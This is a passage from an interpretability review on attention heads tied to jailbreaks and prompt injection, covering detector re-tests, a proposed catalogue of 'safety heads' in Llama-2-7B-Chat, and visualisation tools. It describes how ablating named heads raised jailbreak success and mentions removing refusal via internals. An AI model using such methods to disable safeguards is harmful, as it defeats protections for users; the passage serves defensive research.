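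### Two re-tests from October 2026

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the public code does not match the formula in the original paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the combined attention on the instruction and the data. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a sink, 0.08 to the instruction and 0.02 to the data, the formula gives 0.08 and the code gives 0.80. The ratio removes the effect of the sink, but it still tends to fall as the data gets longer.

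Kawasaki and Lee corrected an error that misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data in some models, then tested the detector on the same five models. They added three benchmarks in which a model reads emails or the output of software tools. They also built a classifier that uses every head and gives more weight to heads whose attention shifts consistently in either direction. The table shows average AUROC.

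| Benchmark | Original detector, original sentences | Original detector, heads re-selected on the benchmark | New classifier, trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The first column confirms the original result on deepset but shows near-chance accuracy on AgentDojo, where an agent carries out multi-step tasks. Its prompts are much longer, and an injection is a small part of the tool output. Selecting heads again on AgentDojo barely helped the original detector, but the new classifier reached 0.94. The attention weights therefore seem to contain a usable signal that the original selection rule misses.

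Results for Qwen2-1.5B suggest why. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the model's heads attended more to the instruction under attack, and the original rule discards all such heads. The classifier's weights for AgentDojo were also unlike its weights for any other dataset, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17 (1 would mean the same pattern of weights). Which heads matter therefore depends on the kind of prompt, even within one model. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples. They don't interpret individual heads because many changed sign when they resampled the data.

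None of these tests fully controls for length. The closest is LLMail-Inject, for which Kawasaki and Lee had a language model remove the injections from the attack emails to make harmless ones. The surrounding text stays the same, but removing an injection normally shortens the email. Replacing the injection with a harmless sentence of equal length would have avoided this.

The second re-test separates successful attacks from failed ones. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) selected new sets of heads in two recent open models, 19 in Qwen3.6-35B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts, and had a language model judge whether each response followed the injected instruction.

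| Attacks compared with harmless prompts | Qwen3.6 AUROC | Gemma 4 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Successful | 0.949 | 0.887 |
| Unsuccessful | 0.691 | 0.636 |

The detector was much better at recognising injections that the model followed than those it did not follow. PIShield, a detector that uses the residual stream at the last token, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for unsuccessful ones on Qwen3.6. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield detects whether an injection is present, while a shift in attention is more closely related to the injection's influence on the response. This supports selecting heads by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, as Li and colleagues did.

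Length could still contribute to the difference. The harmless prompts share the attacks' template but not their length, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length or attack type may affect the scores. They also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that contain extra text. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma 4 but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen3.6. The gap between successful and failed attacks is about 0.25 in both models, so the extra text is unlikely to be the main cause. Comparing successful and failed attacks of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

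## What a catalogue entry should record

Researchers have published several lists of jailbreak-associated heads, but the lists are hard to compare, and no one appears to maintain a shared catalogue. Zhou and colleagues name one head in their text, show the effects of all 1,024 in a colour map, and release their code. Yin and colleagues also release code, but their paper gives the full list of compromised heads only as coloured cells in a chart. Deng and colleagues name two heads as examples and chart the rest of their top ten.

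### General catalogues of attention heads

Two existing catalogues, neither about jailbreaks, offer examples to follow. The 2024 survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* sorts heads from many papers by function. Another 2024 project used sparse autoencoders to inspect every head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. A survey covers more models but relies on the tests the original papers used. Inspecting every head in one model applies the same test throughout and also shows which heads did nothing notable.

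A newer example is Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text. The tool's public version covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and some heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Two of the paper's case studies show how a narrow test can mislead, though the paper isn't a catalogue of jailbreak heads.

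Earlier work had found a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also connects the parts of long words and the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". A second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seems to more generally find earlier content that the model is about to repeat. Names such as "safety head" could be equally misleading, because they come from tests on harmful requests.

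### The fields

Each field in the table below guards against a particular error.

| Field | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and numbering | Exact version, chat template, and whether layers and heads start at 0 or 1 | Looking up the wrong head |
| Attack and prompts | Attack family, dataset, and which attacks succeeded | Treating a head found on plain requests, or on one attack, as a general jailbreak head |
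| Tokens | Source and destination tokens | Confusing attention to the request with attention to the attack |
| Attention | The measure, and its value on harmless prompts of the same length | Mistaking an effect of prompt length for an effect of the attack |
| Output | The direction used, and scores on harmless, harmful and attack prompts | Guessing what a head writes from where it attends |
| Intervention | What replaced the head's output, the control, the effect size and the grader | Mistaking general disruption for a loss of refusal |
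| Ordinary text | What the head does on a broad sample of text | Naming a head after one of several behaviours |
| Replication | Who repeated the test, on which prompts, including failures | Treating a chance result as established |

The output field needs a harmless baseline as much as the attention field does. In Llama-3-8B, He and colleagues scored the refusal signal head on a scale where 1 is its average on plain harmful requests. The head scored 0.56 on harmless prompts and 0.35 under ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and places it inside a task such as filling in a table. The attack therefore pushed the head below its normal level for a harmless question. Without the harmless baseline, 0.35 would look like partial suppression.

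An entry should also say how many random groups of heads served as a control and how much their results varied. When Yin and colleagues altered random heads in Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate averaged 10.2% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 11.6 points. Some random groups must have weakened refusal far more than others, so a single group could have given a misleading comparison.

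A good control can also show whether an effect comes from the choice of heads or from the procedure alone. Deng and colleagues built a defence that amplifies safety heads in one run of the model and continuation heads in another, then shifts the model's predictions towards the first run and away from the second. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this defence cut the success rate of their jailbreak on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%. The same procedure with random heads cut it only to 53%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of heads. The 10% is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same dataset to choose the strength of the defence. An entry should therefore say which data were used to choose heads and settings, and which were kept for testing.

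An entry should give the head's score and the cut-off, not just whether the head made the list, so that readers can apply a different cut-off. Yin and colleagues found that changing the amount of smoothing applied to the score distributions barely affected the ranking of heads but did affect which heads made the list. In Llama-2-7B, doubling the smoothing produced a list of compromised heads whose overlap with the original was only 0.55 (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one).

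### A worked entry for head 2-26

The entry below uses Zhou and colleagues' results for the head they considered most important to safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A dash marks an unknown.

| Field | Head 2-26 |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Position | Layer 2, head 26 |
| Numbering starts at | — |
| Attack family | None (plain harmful requests) |
| Prompts | JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct, in a plain question-and-answer layout |
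| Source tokens | — |
| Destination tokens | — |
| Attention | Patterns drawn for three harmful requests |
| Attention on harmless prompts | — |
| What the head writes | — |
| Intervention | Flattening the attention pattern |
| Control | Flattening each of the other heads in turn |
| Grader | Keyword list, with filters for short and repetitive answers |
| Effect size | Largest of the 1,024 heads; exact figure — |
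| Behaviour on ordinary text | — |
| Replication by another group | — |

The effect size is the most surprising field to leave blank, since the same paper reports several large numbers. The rise in attack success from 0.04 to 0.64 isn't the effect of any single head. Flattening the top-ranked head for a whole dataset raised the rate by 0.63 on Malicious Instruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench. That head is probably 2-26, but it isn't named in the results table. A third figure, a success rate of 0.72, is attributed to one head in the paper's introduction and to three in a later table.

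In the control, flattening most other heads had a negligible effect, so flattening a head doesn't generally break refusal. The control doesn't rule out that flattening 2-26 disturbs later layers, for instance if this head normally attends mostly to an attention sink.

The entry leaves "ordinary text" blank even though Zhou and colleagues tested the altered model on five standard tasks. Those tests measure what the model can do without its safety heads, not what head 2-26 normally does. In another experiment, they disabled a safety head and gave the model a long system prompt telling it to be harmless. The model sometimes responded to a harmful request by repeating part of that prompt. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to conflicting instructions, but more general disruption to the model could also explain it.

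The three drawn attention patterns are all for harmful requests, so they also can't show whether the head attends differently when a request is harmless.

### Five lists for one model

At least five studies name heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fourth row below lists only one of the 20 compromised heads, and the last row comes from RDSHA, which ranks heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction.

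| Source | Heads named | Prompts | What put them on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2-26 | Plain harmful requests | Flattening the head produced more harmful answers |
| He and colleagues | L21H14, L26H04 | Plain harmful and harmless prompts | They write towards "Sorry" and "Sure" |
| Deng and colleagues | (27, 7), (13, 17) | Harmful requests with a forced agreeing opening | Zeroing them raised or lowered attack success |
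| Yin and colleagues | L0H11 and others, mostly in layers 0 to 3 | Plain requests and successful attacks | Their push towards refusal fell under attack |
| RDSHA | 12.0, 12.1, 16.0, 16.30 | Harmful prompts | Large output along the refusal direction |

Anyone comparing these labels first has to establish whether each list counts from 0 or 1, because a different starting number could make two identical lists appear to have nothing in common. The RDSHA label 12.0 shows that its head numbers start at 0. He and colleagues number layers from 0 when describing the model, but they also call L21H14 the 14th head in the 21st layer, which would be literally correct only if both counts started at 1.

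Deng and colleagues don't state whether their numbering starts at 0 or 1, or which coordinate is the layer. They describe their key heads as lying in the middle to late layers, so the layer probably comes first, which would put head (27, 7) in layer 27 of 32 rather than layer 7. This uncertainty doesn't hide any agreement in the table, because no two of the named heads match even if one shifts the labels by one or swaps the coordinates of Deng and colleagues' heads.

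The lists lack overlap mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Yin and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 14, so L21H14, L26H04 and (27, 7) could not have appeared on their list. The word-based scores of He and colleagues favour late layers, so they would probably miss 2-26.

The results for (27, 7) are also compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who flattened every head and found that few mattered. Tests on plain requests could miss a slight weakening of refusal that shows up during an attack, as with Kwon's null result.

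Two comparisons would come closer to testing whether the lists disagree. The first is to check whether head 2-26 is among the compromised heads, since both results concern early heads that affect the refusal of plain requests. The chart by Yin and colleagues covers layer 2, and their released code should make this easy to check. A match would be only modest evidence of agreement, because it could happen by chance. If more than 60% of the 20 compromised heads are in the first four layers, at least 13 of the 128 heads there are on the list, so a head picked at random from those layers would have about a 10% chance of being on it.

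The other comparison is between L21H14 and (27, 7), which are both said to support refusal. Zeroing L21H14 during the attack that Deng and colleagues studied would show whether it also counts as a safety head by their test. Scoring (27, 7) on "Sorry" and "Sure" would show whether it also passes the test used for L21H14.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose two methods each choose ten heads at random from the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each head on the first list has a 10/1,024 chance of being on the second, so the expected number in common is

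10 × 10 / 1,024 ≈ 0.1

Two random top-ten lists have about a 9% chance of sharing at least one head and about a 0.4% chance of sharing two or more. One shared head is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree, while two would be fairly strong evidence. The flattening and scaling lists of Zhou and colleagues share almost no heads, so by this standard they agree little better than random lists would.

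The calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen, but most methods favour certain layers. If both lists came entirely from the same four layers (128 heads), the expected overlap would be 100/128, or about 0.8, so two shared heads would be unremarkable. It would be fairer to compare the real lists with random lists drawn from the same layers.

False positives are a problem even for a single list. If none of the 1,024 heads in a model matters, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them will still produce about ten false positives, enough to fill a top-ten list. A method that only ranks heads has no protection against this, because it produces a top ten whether or not any head matters.

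Repeating the test on new prompts removes most of these errors. If ten spurious heads go through a second, independent test with the same 1% error rate, about 0.1 of them should pass on average. The alternative is a stricter threshold of about 0.005% per head, which is the usual 5% divided by 1,024. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% but could miss heads with small effects.

Some published effects are small. Deng and colleagues found that zeroing one safety head raised the success rate on JailbreakBench from 26% to 28%, or two more answers out of 100 requests. Zeroing one random head lowered the rate on MaliciousInstruct by the same amount, from 58% to 56%. The larger effects of zeroing three safety heads are more convincing, but they don't show how much each head contributes.

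### Why retraining can void an entry

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping two heads, together with all their matrices, would not change the model's behaviour. Two models trained from different random starting points can therefore learn similar heads in different places.

Fine-tuning often leaves heads in the same positions, as He and colleagues found for the refusal and affirmation heads of Llama-2 and Vicuna at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, the heads responded differently to attacks, so an entry copied from Llama-2 to Vicuna would misstate their behaviour. DeepInception lowered the refusal head's score to 0.10 in Llama-2-7B-Chat but only to 0.76 in Vicuna-7B, and ReNeLLM lowered it to 0.38 in Llama-2-7B-Chat but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

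Further safety training can also change what a head does. Deng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate the answers of their defended model. Their jailbreak's success rate on MaliciousInstruct fell from 58% to 12%, with no intervention on the copy's heads at runtime. Heads (27, 7) and (13, 17) may have different roles in that copy than in the original. Attention head-level dropout is even more likely to make an entry out of date, because it trains the model not to depend on particular heads for refusal.

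An entry should identify the exact weights file, for example by a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents), because a developer may update a model without changing its product name. After an update, researchers can use the old entry to choose which heads to test first, but they need to measure the effect sizes again.

### The risk of publishing lists

A list of heads that support refusal could help someone disable refusal. Yin and colleagues reply that the attacks they studied were already public, that their interventions require access to the model's internals, and that defenders are held back more by a poor understanding of why attacks work than by a shortage of attacks to study.

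The second reply is weaker than it seems, because anyone can download the open models on these lists and get full access to their internals. A better argument is that people with this access can already remove refusal in other ways, such as by using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published, so a list of heads probably adds little. The list also gives little direct help against a closed model, where the same labels would refer to unrelated heads.

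Deng and colleagues say they aim to understand failures of safety training, and they discourage using their findings to weaken safeguards. But their appendix prints the beginnings of harmful answers that the models gave after the researchers amplified continuation heads. A catalogue doesn't need to reproduce any prompts or answers. It can instead name the public dataset and report the success rate, the control and the grader.

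Recording interventions is harder, because the details that let others repeat an experiment may also let them misuse it. A catalogue could reduce this risk by prioritising experiments that strengthen refusal, such as amplifying safety heads or restoring a head's normal output during an attack. These experiments also provide causal evidence about a head, but only that it is sufficient to strengthen refusal, not that it is necessary.

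## How attention patterns are drawn

For a 500-token prompt, one head's attention pattern contains 125,250 weights, and Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads. Nobody can read that many numbers, so every picture of attention either leaves most of them out or combines them.

### Pictures of one head

A heatmap shows the whole pattern, with colours in place of numbers. Rows usually stand for attending tokens and columns for the tokens they attend to, as in the "Rain fell all night" table. A vertical stripe means many tokens attend to the same earlier one, which is often an attention sink. A stripe just below the diagonal means each token attends to the one before it. In a jailbreak prompt, the chat-template tokens' rows are the first to check, to see whether their largest weights fall on the request or on the attack.

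Attention sinks make heatmaps harder to read. A column of weights near 0.90 takes up most of the colour range, so weights of 0.02 and 0.08 look almost the same. Hiding that column makes the other weights easier to tell apart, but the caption should mention this because the visible weights in a row no longer sum to 1. In long prompts, several cells may also share one pixel, which can hide a single strong weight.

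A second kind of picture shows attention as lines between tokens. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) shows the text twice, with attending tokens on the left and the tokens they attend to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and selecting a token hides the lines from all the others. Vig used this to compare two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question. The prompts differ only in the pronoun that follows. In one GPT-2 head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor", which suggests that the model may encode a gender bias.

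When attention is drawn as lines, one strong link is easier to notice than many weak ones. If 40 suffix tokens receive 0.01 each, together they receive 0.40 of the head's attention, but a reader would probably notice a single request token with 0.15 instead.

Coloured text prints the prompt once and shades each token, which suits long prompts better. It shows only one number per token, so the caption has to define that number. One option is the weight each token receives from a chosen position, such as the last template token. HeadVis, the Anthropic tool introduced in the previous section, instead shades each token by the largest weight it gives to any other token. Pressing a keyboard key switches to the largest weight each token receives. A brightly shaded suffix token is a destination in the first HeadVis view and a source in the second, so a reader who confuses the two views will get the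 direction of the link backwards.

### Pictures of many heads

A layer-by-head grid has one row per layer and one column per head. Vig filled each cell with a thumbnail of the head's pattern, so users could look for an unusual shape and enlarge it. In BERT, an older Google model that can read two sentences together, the heads that connect the sentences have cross-hatched thumbnails. But a thumbnail shows only the rough shape of a pattern, so a strong link from one template token to one suffix token would be too small to see.

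Other grids, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, give each head a single coloured cell. The colour shows the effect of altering the head or a change in its output. It does not show where the head attends, although the charts look much like attention maps.

To save space, some charts average over all the heads in a layer, which can hide the one that matters. Suppose one of 32 heads gives 0.90 of its attention to the attack tokens and the other 31 give 0.02 each. The average is

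(0.90 + 31 × 0.02) / 32 = 1.52 / 32 ≈ 0.05

A layer in which every head gives the attack 0.0475 of its attention has the same average, though none of them attends to it much. If a change to the prompt cut the first head's share from 0.90 to 0.10, the average would fall only from 0.0475 to 0.0225. Changes can also cancel out in the average, since one head may gain as much attention to the attack as another loses. Plotting a dot for every head avoids these problems and takes up little more space.

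Averaging over prompts carries the same risk. A head that attends to the attack in only one kind of jailbreak will look unremarkable in an average over ten kinds.

### Comparing parts of a prompt

A segment plot has one line for each part of the prompt, such as the request, the attack and the chat template, and shows how much that part contributes at each layer. Ben-Tov and colleagues plot the dominance score this way. Because that score includes the OV circuit, their charts show more than a plot of attention weights alone. Both kinds of plot hide which tokens within a segment matter, and adding up the heads in a layer also hides which heads matter.

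Segment plots also depend on correct boundaries. Gupta and Tembey recorded where each segment started and ended when they assembled a prompt, instead of searching for the text afterwards. They then converted these positions into token positions and checked that the tokens matched the intended text.

A head can be scored by dividing its attention to the instruction by its total attention to the instruction and the untrusted content, the kind of ratio used in Attention Tracker's public code. This ratio can hide how little attention the head pays to either segment. A head that gives the instruction 0.60 and the untrusted content 0.30 scores 0.67, and so does a head that gives them 0.02 and 0.01, so a plot of the ratio should also show the total.

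A difference map subtracts the weights for a refused request from the weights for its jailbroken version, and usually shows increases in one colour and decreases in another. The two prompts have different lengths, so most cells have no exact counterpart. If the attack is a suffix, only rows after the end of the request can differ, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to the suffix.

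Adding up the weights in each segment avoids the problem of unmatched cells. The table uses invented weights from the last template token. Its middle column is a control with harmless text of the same length as the attack.

| Segment | Plain request | Harmless text added | Attack added | Attack minus plain | Attack minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
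| Request | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Added text | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Chat template | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The harmless text alone lowers attention to the request by 0.03, so only 0.17 of the 0.20 drop is specific to the attack. Each difference column sums to zero because the weights always sum to 1. A map of the request alone would show the drop but not where the attention went.

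### Tools before HeadVis

Vig's tool, BertViz, extended an earlier one by Llion Jones. Besides the line drawings and the grid, it has a view that multiplies a query vector by each key vector, element by element, to show how a head computes its attention weights. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreased with distance, and a few of the elements seemed to cause most of the decrease.

BertViz still works with many current models, but its query-and-key view supports only three older ones, according to the documentation reproduced on Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page. The documentation also warns that the tool may run slowly on long texts, which is a drawback for many-shot jailbreaks. Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* page, last updated in April 2025, dates the latest code change to August 2023, but RepoPi's *bertviz* page lists one from January 2026, so someone still maintains the tool at least occasionally.

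*exBERT* (2019) describes a tool that combines an attention view with a search for similar tokens in a large body of text. SourcePulse's undated *exbert* page lists the latest change to the tool's code as two years old. CircuitsVis, a set of interactive charts for interpretability research, dates from 2022. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *CircuitsVis* page listed its latest change as December 2024.

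The tools so far mostly show attention in one text at a time. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead plotted a head's queries and keys from many texts as points on one chart. They wanted each query to lie close to the keys it attends to, but queries and keys often formed separate clusters.

They added the same vector to every key to bring the clouds together. This changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the weights after softmax stay the same. In the "Rain fell all night" example, scores of 7, 6, 5 and 5 would give the same weights as 2, 1, 0 and 0.

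The resulting shapes can suggest what a head does. In BERT, for instance, a spiral meant that tokens attend to the next token. Unlike the chat models discussed here, BERT can attend to later tokens. But the chart reduces 64-number vectors to two or three dimensions, and one expert who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust the shapes. The chart also leaves out the value vectors, so it doesn't show what a head copies.

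### How HeadVis works

HeadVis also draws on many texts, but it adds ways to examine what a head matches and what it copies. Users start with a scatter plot in which each dot represents a head. They can set the axes to the layer, the head number or any of several measures, such as how evenly a head spreads its attention. Heads at the extremes of a measure are often the easiest to interpret.

For a chosen head, HeadVis shows example texts sorted into ten groups by each text's largest attention weight. The lower groups are useful because a head's strongest examples may not be typical of it. These weights exclude the first token of every text, so they don't show how much the head uses that token as a sink. HeadVis also lists the tokens that attend most strongly on average (the top query tokens) and those that receive the most attention (the top key tokens).

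The next view helps check whether a head has several separate behaviours. HeadVis takes the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest outputs and collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, and plots the vectors along those directions. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one behaviour. Luger and colleagues treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions of greatest variation don't necessarily affect attention.

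HeadVis can also break one attention link into features of the kind that sparse autoencoders find. QK attribution splits the attention score from position i to position j into pairs of features:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) · f_b(j) · w_ab

Here f_a(i) is the strength of feature a at the attending position, f_b(j) is the strength of feature b at the attended position, and w_ab measures how well the QK circuit matches the two features. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and w_ab is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Each extra point multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so 3 points multiply it by about 20. OV attribution treats the output similarly, pairing features at the source with features the head writes at the destination.

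The open release, which Anthropic doesn't maintain, contains the interface but not a finished program for running a model behind it. Luger and colleagues supply outlines of the missing code and suggest having Claude complete them. Users have to write the part that accepts their own text, and attribution requires a trained network that supplies features. The release also omits a function in Anthropic's version that ranks all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens.

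Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now hosts the tool. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The models include Gemma-3-27B-IT, which Google trained to follow instructions, so researchers can look up some heads in chat models without running anything themselves.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

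Luger and colleagues' first example is a kind of induction head. When a text repeats an earlier token, an ordinary induction head attends to whatever followed that token the first time and helps the model predict it again. The head in Haiku 3.5 does this for rhymes. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

The head with this pattern helps predict where a line ends, though a reader might think it finds rhyming words for the model to use. QK attribution showed that the head matches a word with an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break that follows a similar sound, and according to the OV attribution, it then copies the line break. The head would have been easy to miss with the measure that HeadVis uses to find induction heads, which counts only exact repetitions.

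The second head is the line-width head from the previous section, which also connects the parts of years and of long words. These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours.

The description was still incomplete. Haiku 3.5 splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so the head seemed likely to treat them all alike. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The example texts and attributions had not shown this limit.

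The answer-selection head, the third example, produced a single cloud in the PCA view. QK attribution was more informative. It showed that the head matched features at the source that mark some content as relevant with features at the destination that suggest the model is about to repeat such content. The features differed across multiple-choice questions, a sentiment task and a dialogue, but their roles were the same.

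Luger and colleagues then looked at how the head's key matrix transforms these features. Features that were almost unrelated in the residual stream ended up close together, as if they were interchangeable to the head. Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced because they checked only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

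The fourth head attends mostly between names of places and people. In lists that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from a group to the item that didn't belong. "Europe", for example, attended to "Zambia" in a list of otherwise European countries. They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The figure expected by chance is about 20%.

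The QK circuit explains this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head computes queries and keys, the average falls to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore lowers the score of a country's own cities, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression.

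In one example from ordinary text, the fourth head's attention still looked like noise because it went from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The fourth head was responding to that information, not to the word itself.

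To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the first comparison suggests, because replacing Ivory Coast with a typical African country already lowers the attention by 0.60, and choosing Zambia lowers it by a further 0.19. Many of the head's other examples don't clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what the head does.

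### Applying these steps to a jailbreak head

Luger and colleagues did not study jailbreaks, but researchers could use the same steps on a candidate such as head 2-26 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Although HeadVis has no built-in measure of refusal, its scatter plot can show any number that describes a head. One axis could show how much each head's push towards refusal changes under attack, and the other could show the effect of ablating that head. Heads at the extremes of both axes would be worth examining first.

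The example texts would show what the head does in ordinary use. Neuronpedia's examples come from a general collection of text that probably contains few jailbreaks, so their absence from a head's top examples would be weak evidence that the head doesn't respond to them. A second collection should therefore contain harmless requests, refused requests, failed attacks and successful attacks, all of matched length and in the model's chat template. For head 2-26, researchers should also record attention to the first token, which HeadVis leaves out of its maximum weights. This would help them check whether flattening could have caused the disturbance described earlier.

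In the PCA view, colouring the points by type of prompt would show whether the head separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or only long templates from short questions. If the clusters still followed the harmfulness of the request when the template stayed the same, that would rule out the second explanation.

Attribution could show which features connect the template tokens to the request or the attack. But it explains the attention score between only one pair of tokens at a time, and attack tokens can draw attention away from the request without changing the request's score. Researchers therefore also need to examine the scores between the template tokens and the attack tokens.

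The country swaps suggest a way to test an explanation, such as that a head responds to dangerous subject matter. Researchers could replace only the harmful term in a jailbreak prompt with many harmless ones and measure the head's attention each time. Using many replacements would show how much the attention changes after any edit. Even a clear result would only describe what the head responds to, and researchers would still need an intervention to test whether refusal depends on the head.

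### Getting attention weights from current models

All these pictures require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer closed models rarely provide. With open models, the practical obstacle is that fast attention code computes each head's output in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights. Gupta and Tembey switched to slower code, known as eager attention, to get these weights.

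Storing every head's full attention table soon becomes impractical. For a 10,000-token prompt, each table has 100 million cells, including the blank ones. At two bytes per cell, the tables for 1,024 heads would take up about 205 gigabytes. If only the last template token matters, researchers can save just its row from each table, which takes about 20 megabytes in total.

HeadVis saves space by storing only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. This works well for finding strong links but can distort totals. If 200 request tokens receive weights of 0.001 each, together they receive 0.20 of the head's attention, but a threshold of 0.01 would remove them all. Researchers should therefore calculate segment totals before discarding small weights.

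Some newer models are hybrids, with full attention in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.6-35B, Gupta and Tembey could read full attention patterns in only ten layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). The other layers in a hybrid typically update a compressed summary of the text as they process it, so they have no ordinary attention pattern to draw. They can still carry information from the attack to the chat template. A grid should mark these layers as missing, because colouring them as zero would wrongly suggest that they carry none.

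## Does a large attention weight show that a token matters?

Suppose a chart shows that one head, at the last chat-template token, gives 0.40 of its attention to a single token in a jailbreak suffix. Many readers would conclude that the suffix token matters to the model's answer. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The head gives the token a large weight.
2. A large weight means a large contribution to the head's output.
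3. What the head copies from that position is information about that token.
4. The contribution affects the answer.

The chart establishes only the first. Researchers have tested the others, though mostly on models much smaller than current chat models.

### From weight to contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured a token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head adds for it:

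contribution of token j = A_ij · |W_OV x_j|

In the "Rain fell all night" example, suppose the OV circuit produces a vector of length 0.1 for "Rain" and 2 for "fell". "Rain" has a weight of 0.61 and contributes 0.61 × 0.1, or about 0.06. The token "fell" has a weight of only 0.22 but contributes 0.22 × 2 = 0.44, about seven times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph. The separators received very large attention weights but contributed little, because the OV circuits produced short vectors for them. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69).

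For ordinary words, however, the correlation was only −0.06, and in an average head the vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. An ordinary word with several times the weight of another therefore usually contributes more. Some heads are less predictable, and in the most variable one the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Translation offers an independent check, because people can mark which German word corresponds to each English one. Kobayashi and colleagues matched the words in a translation model in two ways, by largest weight and by largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer affected the error rate more than the choice of measure.

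A vector's length also leaves out its direction. Two long vectors can cancel out, and a long vector may have nothing to do with refusal. The dominance score takes direction into account, which avoids the cancellation problem.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink. In chat models, the usual sink is the first token, which sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide gives a common explanation, which is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend somewhere. Attending to a position that contributes almost nothing leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

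*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the first token's role as a sink to the causal mask, which lets every later token attend to the first token but restricts the first token to attending to itself. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues found a circuit spanning two blocks of the model that produces the sink regardless of the first token's meaning.

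*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed mechanism. Attention averages vectors from several positions, which tends to reduce their variance (how widely their numbers are spread). The first token has no other vectors to average with, so its variance stays higher, and a few neurons in the MLPs amplify the difference. The researchers created sinks at other positions by changing the mask or raising the variance of a chosen token's vector.

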